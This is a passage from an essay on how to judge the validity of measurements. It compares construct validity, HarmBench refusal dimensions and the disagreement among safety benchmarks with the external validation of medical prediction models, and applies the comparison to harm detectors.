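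In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) take the less absolute view that validity is a matter of degree. They describe seven aspects of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, evaluators can ask whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measures of it, and whether it picks up something unrelated. A detector can therefore have good evidence on one aspect and poor evidence on another.

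They also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and counts arrests as crimes. Its predictions would probably agree with those of other software that counts arrests as crimes, and all of them would share the errors in arrest records. Similarly, a word list may agree with an automatic toxicity score because both respond to swearing, although both miss politely worded threats.

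Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench measures a single ability. They used part of the results for 81 chatbots on 398 requests to predict the rest. A statistical model that gave each chatbot one refusal ability predicted less well than a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The best version with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the version with three.

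They conclude that the overall score doesn't measure a single tendency to refuse harm, though claims about particular behaviours can still hold. The 100 copyright requests may account for much of the difference, since reproducing song lyrics has little in common with helping to build a weapon. A developer who sees only the average can't tell which kind of request a chatbot or a detector handles badly.

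*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. Passing one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of passing another, even if both are labeled as toxicity benchmarks.

Medicine has a longer tradition of external validation, in which researchers test a prediction model on patients from another hospital or a later period. Van Calster and colleagues consider this essential, but they call a single study "only a snapshot" because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. In a study of 104 models of heart disease risk, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

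A model for finding hip fractures in X-rays had a problem much like that of trigger words in benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.78, but this fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, sex and other respects, and whose X-rays had been ordered in similar ways and taken on similar scanners. The model had apparently relied on which patients got which kind of scan.

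Medical researchers often fall short of their own standards. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models that predict the outcomes of an infection in dialysis patients. Only one met the review's strict definition of external validation, and researchers had not tested any of them prospectively, by following patients forward in time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that many models perform poorly even after some form of validation, and that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for use.

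The two positions are closer than they seem. Raji and colleagues accept tests of well-defined tasks. Van Calster and colleagues deny that any test proves a model will work everywhere, but they would be reassured if a model did well in tens of varied locations. Bayes' rule supports this, because each success in a new kind of setting makes success in the next one more likely, provided that a poor model would have failed in some of those settings.

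This reasoning works better for hip fractures than for harm. A fracture is the same in every hospital, and doctors can usually confirm it, but a message that counts as harmful on a mental health forum may be ordinary on a site for security researchers. Good results from many forums can support the claim that a detector finds threats or slurs on similar forums, but they provide little evidence about kinds of harm that the tests didn't include.

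Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before anyone uses a model in a new place. They cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, far more than the 33 threats in LatchBio's test.
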